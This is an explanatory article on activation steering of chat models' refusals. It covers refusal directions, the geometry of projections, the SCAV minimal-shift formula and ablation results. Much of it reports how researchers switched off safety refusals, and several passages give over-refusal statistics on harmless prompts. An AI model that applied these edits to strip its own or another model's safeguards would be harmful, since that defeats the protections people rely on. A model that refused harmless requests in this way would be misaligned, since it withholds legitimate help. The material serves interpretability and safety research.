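# Steering a Language Model's Refusals with Concept Vectors: How Perpendicular Shifts in Activation Space Work and When They Succeed

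## Hidden representations, refusals and directions in space

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the weights learned in training stay the same. An edit can add a vector to the activations, remove part of them, or rotate them. Researchers have used the technique to change a model's topic, tone, truthfulness and refusals. A chat model refuses when it declines a request, typically with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found in each a direction that controlled this behaviour. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made the model answer many harmful ones. This is called a refusal direction, and it is one kind of concept vector, a direction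 along which a concept grows stronger or weaker.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token using those probabilities.

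The property of a layer that matters most for steering is that it adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. If *x* is the vector for one token, the attention part computes something from *x* and the earlier tokens and adds it to *x*. The MLP then computes something from that sum and adds it too. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A steering vector added from outside therefore enters the stream the same way a layer's output does, and later layers take it as input along with everything else in the stream.

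An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Papers also call it a hidden representation, a hidden state or an embedding. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Individual entries need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. This is a good reason to look for concepts in directions, which may involve every entry at once, rather than in individual entries.

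Before a chat model receives a question, software wraps it in a chat template, whose marker tokens show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The closing markers come between the request and the answer, so their activations can draw on the whole request, and the model predicts the first token of its reply from the last marker. Arditi and colleagues looked for their refusal directions at these positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides some evidence that the positions themselves matter, reporting that chat models refused harmful instructions much less often without the closing markers. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the last marker before the answer is the one that closes the thinking. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts refusal from activations computed over the full sequence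 of request, reasoning and closing marker.

### How models learn to refuse

A model trained only on raw text has no consistent tendency to refuse. Developers add one by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which the examples pair harmful queries with refusals and training raises the probability of each token in the refusal. This takes little refusal data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses only 160 examples: 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers.

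Besides imitation, developers can train a model on written reasoning that explains why a request is safe or harmful, or on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferable. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the three methods on the same base models. Before any safety training, Google's Gemma-2-9B complied with 72.1% of 420 harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. That figure fell to 31.0% after imitation, 7.9% after training on reasoning and 0.0% after preference training. Training also increased over-refusal. Gemma initially refused 0.4% of 250 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, compared with 36.0% after imitation, 31.6% after preference training and 0.8% after training on reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, however, refused 42.8% of the harmless prompts after the same reasoning-based training. The preference-trained models also learned from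 a different selection of prompts, so the training method may not explain all of the difference between their results and the others.

Refusal suits this kind of research because experimenters can provoke it at will with a list of harmful requests, compare it with responses to a list of harmless ones, and recognise it easily by its stock phrases. Developers also rely on refusal to keep a model from helping with serious harm, so finding an easy way to switch it off matters for safety. Refusal has also mostly been a yes-or-no behaviour. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright.

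The same paper explains why OpenAI moved away from this. Its o3 model answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material when the wording was neutral but refused when the wording sounded malicious, although both versions asked for the same information. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that stops short of usable detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The training reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in the same direction. Labelling such models' responses only as refused or complied loses a good deal of information.

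### Lengths, projections and right angles

The geometry uses only a few operations, which can all be shown in two dimensions. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself.

An activation with only two dimensions can be drawn on paper as an arrow, for example one running straight up from the origin to the point (0, 5). Its length is 5. Suppose the concept vector is the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which leans to the right and has length 1. The inner product of the two is 0 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 4. Because the concept vector has length 1, this number is also the projection, so a perpendicular from the tip of the activation meets the line of the concept vector 4 units from the origin. If the vector stood for "harmful request", 4 would be the activation's score for harmfulness. Subtracting those 4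 units along the concept vector leaves (−2.4, 1.8), an arrow of length 3. Its inner product with the concept vector is −1.44 + 1.44 = 0, which means the two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. The activation and its two parts form a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

All of this also applies to an activation with 1,600 entries, but intuitions about angles from two dimensions are unreliable there. On paper, only one line through the origin is at right angles to a given arrow. In 1,600 dimensions, the directions at right angles to it form a 1,599-dimensional space, and two directions picked at random are almost always close to orthogonal. If both vectors have length 1, their inner product is typically around 1/√1600, or 0.025, in magnitude. A near-right angle between two concept vectors is therefore weak evidence of anything. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on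 the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this observation weakened earlier claims that unrelated concepts are at right angles because of how models organise meaning.

### Four uses of "orthogonal"

Papers on steering apply the word to four different things, and it is easy to confuse them.

One kind of perpendicular shift is at right angles to a classifier's boundary. A linear classifier sorts activations into two classes by a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, train such a classifier to tell malicious requests from safe ones, then move activations at right angles to its boundary because that is the shortest way across. If the boundary in the toy picture is the line where the harmfulness score equals 1, the activation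 reaches it by moving 3 units backwards along the concept vector, but would have to move 3.75 units if it went straight down the page.

Orthogonality can also describe what remains after an edit. Arditi and colleagues erase a refusal direction with directional ablation, which subtracts an activation's projection onto that direction and keeps only the orthogonal remainder, (−2.4, 1.8) in the example. They get the same effect with weight orthogonalization, a permanent change to the weights that prevents any part of the model from writing along the refusal direction.

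In linear algebra, an orthogonal transformation is a rotation or reflection, which changes a vector's direction but not its length. Rotating the activation from (0, 5) to (−4, 3) lowers its score to 0, as ablation does, but keeps its length at 5. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists length-preserving edits among the later refinements of plain addition.

Finally, a vector may be orthogonal to the refusal direction. Adding 2 units of (−0.8, 0.6) takes the activation to (−1.6, 6.2), and the score is still 4. Xu and colleagues illustrate how an earlier steering method can pick such a vector by accident, so that the activation moves parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. "Perpendicular" can therefore describe the shift that changes the score fastest, if it is perpendicular to the boundary, or one that does not change the score at all, if it is perpendicular to the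 concept vector. The second kind is harmless in theory, but real models have many more layers after the edit, and whether the shift affects them has to be tested by experiment.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This geometry is useful only if concepts correspond to directions, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. As formulated in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the hypothesis is that each property has a direction, and an activation's projection onto that direction rises with the presence of the property in the input. An activation can have large projections onto many directions at once, as the Matterhorn's does for tallness, symmetry and peaks in an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

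The idea that language models represent features as directions is a hypothesis, and its strongest form is false. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that models represent all features this way from the claim that they represent some features this way. The first claim has clear counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The second is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that asking whether features are directions makes sense only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

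Their review of work on a small model trained on the board game Othello shows how much a linear classifier's accuracy depends on the choice of feature. Classifiers that labeled the pieces on each square as black or white were 62–75% accurate, while those that labeled them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Even a successful classifier shows only that the information can be read from the model's activations. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see if the output changes to match.

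The hypothesis also does not imply that each concept has its own direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) stresses the problem of superposition, in which a model stores many features in overlapping parts of the same space. A vector computed from a limited set of examples may therefore include other features that happened to occur with the intended one.

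Research on refusal mostly needs only the modest version, which covers one concept in one model at a known layer. Xu and colleagues state this version as an assumption and test it by measuring their classifier's accuracy, which shows that the information can be read from the activations. Editing the activations provides the evidence that the model uses that information. It is less clear why these edits work, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* before offering their own theory.

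### From image classifiers to language models

Concept activation vectors come from research on images, where the aim was to explain networks rather than control them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested, for example, whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, recorded the network's activations for both, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary was their concept activation vector for "striped". They then calculated whether a tiny step along that vector would raise the network's "zebra" score for each zebra picture, and reported the share of pictures for which it did. Because any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even if the sets are meaningless,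 they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts with inconsistent results.

Work on controlling models began separately. Image researchers had made generated faces smile by shifting activations along a "smile" direction, and arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies such as king is to queen as man is to woman. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models in a method called activation addition. The method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model processes a different prompt. With a wedding vector added, GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 entries, mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its completions, against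 about 2% without it. Later that year, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a wider programme of reading and controlling concepts inside models, including honesty, power-seeking and harmlessness. In 2024, Xu and colleagues combined the two lines of work by using the classifier-based vector of Kim and colleagues to push activations from one side of the classifier's boundary to the other.

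### Who can make such edits

Anyone who runs a model with access to its internals can steer it. That includes the developer and, for open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen, anyone with the hardware to run a downloaded copy. Customers of a chat service can only send and receive text. Xu and colleagues therefore edit activations only in models whose parameters are known, although they also used their classifier to search for prompts, some of which appeared to work on GPT-4 too. *Before Retrieval Begins* likewise analyses the internals of open models only, and tests just the outward behaviour of GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5. Researchers outside the companies that own closed models largely have to infer how refusal works in them from open, mostly smaller models.

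## Fitting a safety concept vector and computing the smallest shift

To find a concept vector, researchers start with two sets of prompts that ideally differ only in the concept. For refusals, one set usually contains malicious requests and the other safe ones. Researchers run the model on every prompt and save each layer's activation at one position, usually the last token. For each layer, they then compute a direction from the two sets of activations. Xu and colleagues used 140 prompts of each kind, taking the malicious ones from two public collections and generating the safe ones with GPT-4.

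### Four ways to compute a direction

The simplest way to fit a concept vector is to average the activations for each of the two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. This method is called difference in means, and Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) describe it as the most widely used in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, then scales the resulting vector to length 1, keeping only its direction.

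Even taking an average requires deciding how to weight the data. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, studied models that decide at each step whether to keep reasoning or call a tool such as a web search. They computed a difference within each transcript and then averaged those differences, because transcripts with many more steps than others would have dominated a pooled average.

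Cyberey and colleagues replaced the labels with the model's own predictions. For the concept of gender, they scored each prompt by the probability that the model would answer with a female word minus the probability of a male one. Prompts with scores near zero counted as neutral. They subtracted the average neutral activation from the activations of the other prompts and weighted each result by its prompt's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, projections onto the resulting vector had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores, compared with 0.84 for the plain difference in means. Removing the component along the new vector cut a measure of gender bias from 0.65 to 0.32, while doing the same with the difference-in-means vector only cut it to 0.60. In Ministral-8B, however, the difference in means did slightly better.

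A second method uses principal components. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. According to Xu and colleagues, the representation engineering method of Zou and colleagues randomly pairs activations from the two sets, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and takes a principal component of the differences. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) are equally valid, and other information is needed to determine which one points toward "more harmful". Xu and colleagues report that the method can produce opposite vectors on different runs.

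A third option is to train a linear classifier. It gives each activation *e* a score, *w*·*e* + *b*, where *w* contains one weight for each entry of the activation and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both until malicious prompts get high scores and safe ones low scores. The boundary is the set of points with a score of 0, and *w* is perpendicular to it. Logistic regression, the usual choice, also converts the score into a probability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that difference in means depends only on the centres of the two clouds, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation. The classifier therefore accounts for the clouds' spread.

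Finally, one can search for a direction by its effect on the model's output. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of reasoning correctness, lists this as a separate construction because it uses neither a classifier nor class averages. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) use this method to search for a "birth year" direction in Llama-2-7B. They start with a random direction and two prompts, such as one about a person born in the 1920s and one about a person born in the 1980s. In the first prompt's activation, they replace the component along the direction with the component from the second prompt's activation, then look at which decade the model predicts. Gradient descent over many such pairs adjusts the direction to bring the prediction closer to the second person's decade. This directly optimises the direction's effect on the output, which is what a steering vector is for,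 but every adjustment requires running the model.

### Why the methods disagree

Suppose that activations have two entries and that both clouds have a variance of 4 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second and no correlation between the two. Each cloud's covariance matrix is then Σ = diag(4, 1). Suppose also that the malicious mean is 2 units greater than the safe mean along each axis. The difference in means is then Δμ = (2, 2), which points at 45° to the first axis.

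A good classifier score differs a lot between the clouds and varies little within each one. Along a direction *w*, the averages differ by *w*·Δμ, and the variance within a cloud is *w*ᵀΣ*w*. The ratio (*w*·Δμ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*) is largest when *w* is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, a direction known as Fisher's linear discriminant. If the clouds are Gaussian and equally common, no classifier does better than one whose boundary is perpendicular to this direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression gives the same direction when the clouds share a covariance matrix and the data are unlimited.

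In the example, Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of Δμ by the variance along that axis, giving (2/4, 2/1) = (0.5, 2). This vector points 76° from the first axis, about 31° farther than the difference in means, because scores along the first axis are noisier.

Principal component analysis gives a direction tilted the other way, because the differences between randomly paired activations contain the noise of both clouds as well as the gap between their averages. The second-moment matrix of these differences is 2Σ + ΔμΔμᵀ, with rows (12, 4) and (4, 6). Its leading direction is (2, 1), at 27°. The table compares the three directions, assuming Gaussian clouds and a threshold halfway between the averages.

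| Method | Direction | Angle to first axis | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component of differences | (2, 1) | 27° | 77% |
| Difference in means | (1, 1) | 45° | 81% |
| Linear classifier | (1, 4) | 76° | 87% |

The classifier is the most accurate, but its direction no longer connects the two averages. Turning a typical malicious activation into a typical safe one still requires subtracting (2, 2).

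In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters for concept activation vectors in image-classification models. They added known concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could measure how the activations changed. The classifier's vectors were better at separating pictures with and without the concept, but the difference in means pointed closer to the true change in every layer they compared. They also showed that a classifier's vector depends on units. If the concept's axis is stretched by a factor of 1,000, the classifier needs only a tiny weight on that axis to separate the data equally well, so its vector turns towards the other axes. The difference in means stretches along with the data.

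In a language model, the angle between the two directions depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions from logistic regression and difference in means by their cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. For compassion, the average over layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, so the choice of method hardly mattered. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37°. The two clouds overlapped more for honesty in Qwen, and tilting a classifier's boundary helps more when many points lie close to the boundary.

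### Deriving the shortest shift

The safety concept activation vector (SCAV) of Xu and colleagues comes from logistic regression. For an activation *e* at a given layer, the classifier's probability that the request is malicious is

P(*e*) = sigmoid(*w*·*e* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

They ask for the shortest change to *e* that brings this probability down to a chosen threshold P₀. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so a limit on the probability is also a limit on the score. Its inverse is the logit, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If δ is the change, the requirement is

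*w*·(*e* + δ) + *b* ≤ logit(P₀).

Let *g* be the amount by which the score has to fall, *g* = *w*·*e* + *b* − logit(P₀), and assume it is positive, since otherwise no change is necessary. The requirement then becomes *w*·δ ≤ −*g*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger in magnitude than the product of their lengths, so *g* ≤ |*w*·δ| ≤ ‖*w*‖‖δ‖. Every change that works therefore has a length of at least *g* / ‖*w*‖. The two sides of Cauchy–Schwarz are equal only when the vectors are parallel, so exactly one change achieves this minimum. It lies along *w* / ‖*w*‖, at right angles to the boundary, and its signed length is

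ε = (logit(P₀) − *b* − *w*·*e*) / ‖*w*‖.

A negative ε means moving backwards along *w*, away from the malicious side.

As a toy example, take *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and *e* = (2, 1). The length of *w* is 5 and the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the classifier gives a 99.3% probability that the request is malicious. If P₀ is 0.01, its logit is about −4.6, so the score has to fall by about 9.6, and ε is about −9.6 / 5, or −1.92. The shift moves the activation opposite to the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), from (2, 1) to about (0.85, −0.54).

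Any other direction requires a longer shift or fails. Along the first axis alone, each unit changes the score by only 3, so the activation has to move 3.20 units. Along the second axis alone, it has to move 2.40 units. Along (4, −3), the score changes by 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0 per step, so moving the activation in that direction never changes the classifier's probability.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that the shift is the shortest one that reaches the target probability under a given classifier. One limitation is that this length depends on how steep the classifier is. If *w* and *b* are both halved, the boundary stays in the same place, but the score falls from 5 to 2.5 and the probability changes more slowly with distance, so reaching P₀ = 0.01 takes 2.84 units instead of 1.92. Two classifiers can therefore classify every prompt the same way and still require shifts of different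 lengths.

The other limitation is that ordinary length counts a unit of movement the same in every direction, even though activations naturally vary much more in some directions than in others. If we instead measure movement along each axis in standard deviations, the smallest shift lies along Σ*w*. For Fisher's discriminant, *w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ, so this direction is Δμ, the difference in means. In the example with the two clouds, lowering the score by 5 takes a shift of 2.43 units along *w* or 2.83 along the difference in means. Measured in standard deviations, these shifts are 2.37 and 2.24, so the shift along the difference in means is now shorter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a closely related identity to explain why the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it.

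### Repeating the calculation at each layer

Xu and colleagues fit a separate classifier to each of a model's dozens of layers. While the model runs, their procedure goes through the layers in order, skipping any whose classifier performed poorly on prompts outside its training set, because that classifier's boundary would be unreliable. At each remaining layer, it computes P for the current activation, which already includes the effects of any earlier shifts. If P is below the threshold, it leaves the activation unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the formula to compute a new shift from that layer's *w* and *b*. The strength therefore varies with the prompt and the layer, whereas in ordinary activation addition the experimenter fixes it in advance. Xu and colleagues found that later layers tended to undo a shift made at only one layer, and *Stories in Space* (2026) reports the same for shifts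 along other concepts.

The classifiers' accuracy shows at which layers malicious and safe requests can be told apart. In Vicuna and LLaMA-2, two aligned models, accuracy passed 95% at the tenth or eleventh layer and 98% in the last layers. It was much lower in Alpaca, which had no safety training. In LLaMA-2-7B, the median distance between activations was 58 for two malicious requests, 84 for two safe requests, and 114 for one of each. With this gap, one prompt of each kind was enough to train a usable classifier in the later layers. Over five attempts with different pairs, accuracy was 61–87% at layer 10 and 94–97% at layer 20.

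The comparison with Alpaca is useful because the malicious and safe prompts came from different sources, so a classifier might have learned their writing styles. If style alone explained the accuracy, Alpaca's activations should have separated just as well. Xu and colleagues' further claim that the distinction appears only in safety-trained models seems too strong. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model with light safety training that rarely refuses anything. A linear classifier separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly at the model's best layer and almost perfectly on average.

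Classifier accuracy is also an imperfect guide to which layers to edit. In experiments on steering emotions, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering worked best 7 to 10 layers away from the layer with the best classifier.

### Whether the model uses what the classifier reads

Xu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for choosing directions by rules of thumb. They name the principal-component method and JRE, which keeps only selected entries of the difference between malicious and safe activations. Both depend on the overall arrangement of the two clouds, which may have little to do with the boundary between them. JRE's vector can run parallel to the boundary in their drawings, and the principal component can even point the wrong way. The toy clouds above show a milder version of this problem, with the principal component 49° from the classifier's direction.

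The criticism is fair if the aim is to cross the classifier's boundary. But the classifier isn't part of the model, and Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that its probability doesn't determine the model's behaviour by itself. On one set of harmful requests to LLaMA-2-7B, JRE lowered the classifier's average probability to 0.04%, while the principal-component method lowered it only to 10%. Yet the model answered 76% of the requests under JRE and 90% under the principal-component method. SCAV did better than both, at 96%. The comparison also leaves out plain difference in means, which has often been the stronger baseline in other studies.

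*The Geometry of Truth* made that comparison for truth and falsehood in the LLaMA-2 models. The experimenters trained different kinds of classifier on statements about cities, then shifted the model's activations while it judged whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as confidently as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, logistic regression scored 0.13 for making false statements seem true and 0.19 for making true statements seem false. Difference in means scored 0.77 and 0.90, although both methods classified the translations about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99 and difference in means scored 0.58 and 0.89.

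That study also found the opposite mismatch. A difference-in-means vector trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text was a poor detector of truth in general, but it still scored 0.70 and 0.54 when used to steer the smaller model. Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with tool-use vectors. Adding one cut Llama-3.1-8B's average tool calls on maths problems from 1.93 to 0.35, and projecting it out raised them to 2.25. But the activations at tool calls did not line up with the vector as consistently as they would if the representation were cleanly linear.

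Sadeghi and Becker ran the most systematic test on recent models, examining a range of directions between the classifier's and the difference in means. They added a constant λ to every variance before dividing by it, which gives (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. For the toy clouds, λ = 0 gives the classifier's direction, at 76°. Setting λ to 2.5, the average of the two variances, gives 62°, and λ = 25 gives 48°, close to the 45° of the difference in means. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

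The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance. At that setting, a randomly chosen text with the concept outscored one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which brings the direction much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when reading and steering used the same kind of text. The general pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The tests did not include refusal, so it is unclear how far the result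 applies to SCAV.

Emneby and colleagues explain one way an accurate classifier can be useless for steering. Ordinary regression gives each principal component of the activations a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. For example, if a component the model uses has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4, its weight is 0.25. Another component with a variance of only 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10 and dominates the vector. Ridge regression prevents this by penalising large weights, which amounts to adding a constant to each variance. If the constant is 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001.

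In the paper's birth-year experiment, ordinary regression read the year most accurately, with an error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for ridge regression and 0.69 for the direction found by gradient descent. But exchanging components along the ordinary regression vector left the model's predicted decade as far from the target as no exchange, with an error of 13.7. Ridge regression reduced that error to 7.1 and gradient descent to 6.4. The paper chooses the ridge penalty by its steering effect and recommends doing so in general.

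This may help explain why Xu and colleagues found that SCAV's shifts worked much less well when they trained the classifiers without an L2 penalty, the kind ridge regression uses. The analysis by Emneby and colleagues covers ordinary regression, so it suggests this explanation for logistic regression but doesn't prove it. Another possible cause is that the classifier became too steep without the penalty. When two clouds of activations separate perfectly, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression can grow without limit, and the formula then moves an activation barely past the boundary. Replacing the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, made the shifts fail completely, and neither explanation obviously accounts for that.

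A classifier trained on whether requests are malicious may not capture refusal, because a model may represent harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the open model GPT-OSS. Codestral-Mamba is the extreme case. Its activations distinguish harmful requests perfectly, but it had so little refusal behaviour to strengthen that amplifying the refusal direction never made it refuse at any strength that left the text coherent.

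Refusal may still be an easier target than truthfulness. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to fix medical mistakes that a classifier could detect in a model's activations. Difference-in-means steering did not improve the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the same software changed its refusals. The paper attributes this difference to refusal being a yes-or-no decision that the model makes at its first generated token, while medical reasoning involves many computations that a shift can disturb. However, the refusal test was small, and the model switched from answering to refusing on five prompts.

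### Reducing toxicity and adding a topic

The closed-form shift can also be used for concepts other than safety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, use it to control toxicity, sentiment, style and topic. To remove a concept, they apply the same formula as SCAV. To add one, they require the classifier's probability to be at least a chosen value, which shifts the activation forwards along *w*. In the toy example, raising the shifted activation's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 means raising its score from −4.6 to 4.6, which takes 1.84 units. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compute the strength separately for each prompt, and more toxic prompts tended to receive stronger shifts.

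The researchers built their training sets in two ways. The simpler one labels activations by the kind of prompt, for example one that asks for toxic text and one that asks for the opposite. The other keeps only prompts whose responses showed or lacked the concept as intended, which ties the classifier more closely to what the model does. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, Llama-2-7B-chat's average toxicity score fell from 0.181 to 0.123 with the first kind of training set and to 0.088 with the second. Activation addition at a fixed strength lowered it to 0.162. In the version of the model without chat training, the simpler set did better, lowering toxicity from 0.415 to 0.349, compared with 0.396 for the second set. The gains for sentiment were smaller. With steering, the chat model continued negative film reviews in a positive tone 55.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the researchers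 just asked it to.

Controlling several concepts at once is harder because their vectors overlap, so a shift along one changes the scores of the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a numerical solver to find the set of strengths with the smallest total that satisfies every concept's threshold. When they gradually strengthened a "sports" concept, the text became more about sports while its formality and sentiment stayed fairly steady. Activation addition changed the formality and sentiment but hardly changed the sports content. In one example, the model was asked for dangerous instructions with the sports vector applied, and it still refused but warned against making "any other dangerous sports equipment".

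Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) derive the same formula from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system within set limits. Their method, *LiSeCo*, keeps a concept's score between a lower and an upper bound, and leaves the activation unchanged if the score is already within them. They distinguish control, which guarantees a result, from steering, which only pushes towards one. Their guarantee covers the activations at each edited layer, but the combined shifts over all layers are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, because each shift changes the activations that the next layer receives.

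The guarantee doesn't cover the generated text either. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the edited activations always scored within the chosen range. Lower settings for toxicity and negative sentiment also made the text less toxic and less negative, but even the most extreme settings eliminated neither. Switching from English to Spanish worked much better. On sentences like those used for training, an automatic language classifier gave Llama's output an average probability of 0.987 of being Spanish, and Gemma's 0.913. When the prompts were computer code, these fell to 0.889 and 0.287. On unfamiliar material, Gemma often produced French or Portuguese instead. To extend the guarantee to the text, the classifier that scores activations would have to be right about every activation the model could reach, including those far from its training data.

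## Adding, removing and rotating a component

Once researchers have a direction, they have to decide how to move activations along it. Suppose an activation is *h* = (2, 1) and the refusal direction is the unit vector *r* = (0.6, 0.8). The component of *h* along *r* is *r*·*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so *h* is the sum of 2*r* = (1.2, 1.6) and a remainder of (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to *r* and has length 1.

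### The basic edits

Activation addition computes *h* + α*r*, where the steering strength α can be positive or negative. Directional ablation subtracts the whole component along *r*, giving *h* − (*r*·*h*)*r*. Reflection subtracts that component twice, which flips its sign and keeps the activation's length. A rotation can turn the activation to any chosen angle while also keeping its length.

| Edit | Result | Component along *r* | Length |
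|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.24 |
| Addition, α = 1 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 3.16 |
| Addition, α = −1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Reflection | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 2.24 |
| Rotation to a right angle | (1.79, −1.34) | 0 | 2.24 |

For this activation, addition with α = −2 gives the same result as ablation, and α = −4 gives the same result as reflection. Addition and ablation differ for a second activation, (−0.2, 1.4), whose component along *r* is 1. Adding −2*r* lowers the component to −1, but ablation sets it to 0. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each by whatever amount brings its component to 0. The SCAV shift also varies with the activation, but it is chosen to reach a classifier's target score.

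### The experiment on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of both adding and removing a vector in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in means at every layer and at each closing position of the chat template. They then used separate validation prompts to choose one of these candidate vectors. Adding the chosen vector caused refusals, while removing it suppressed them and hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

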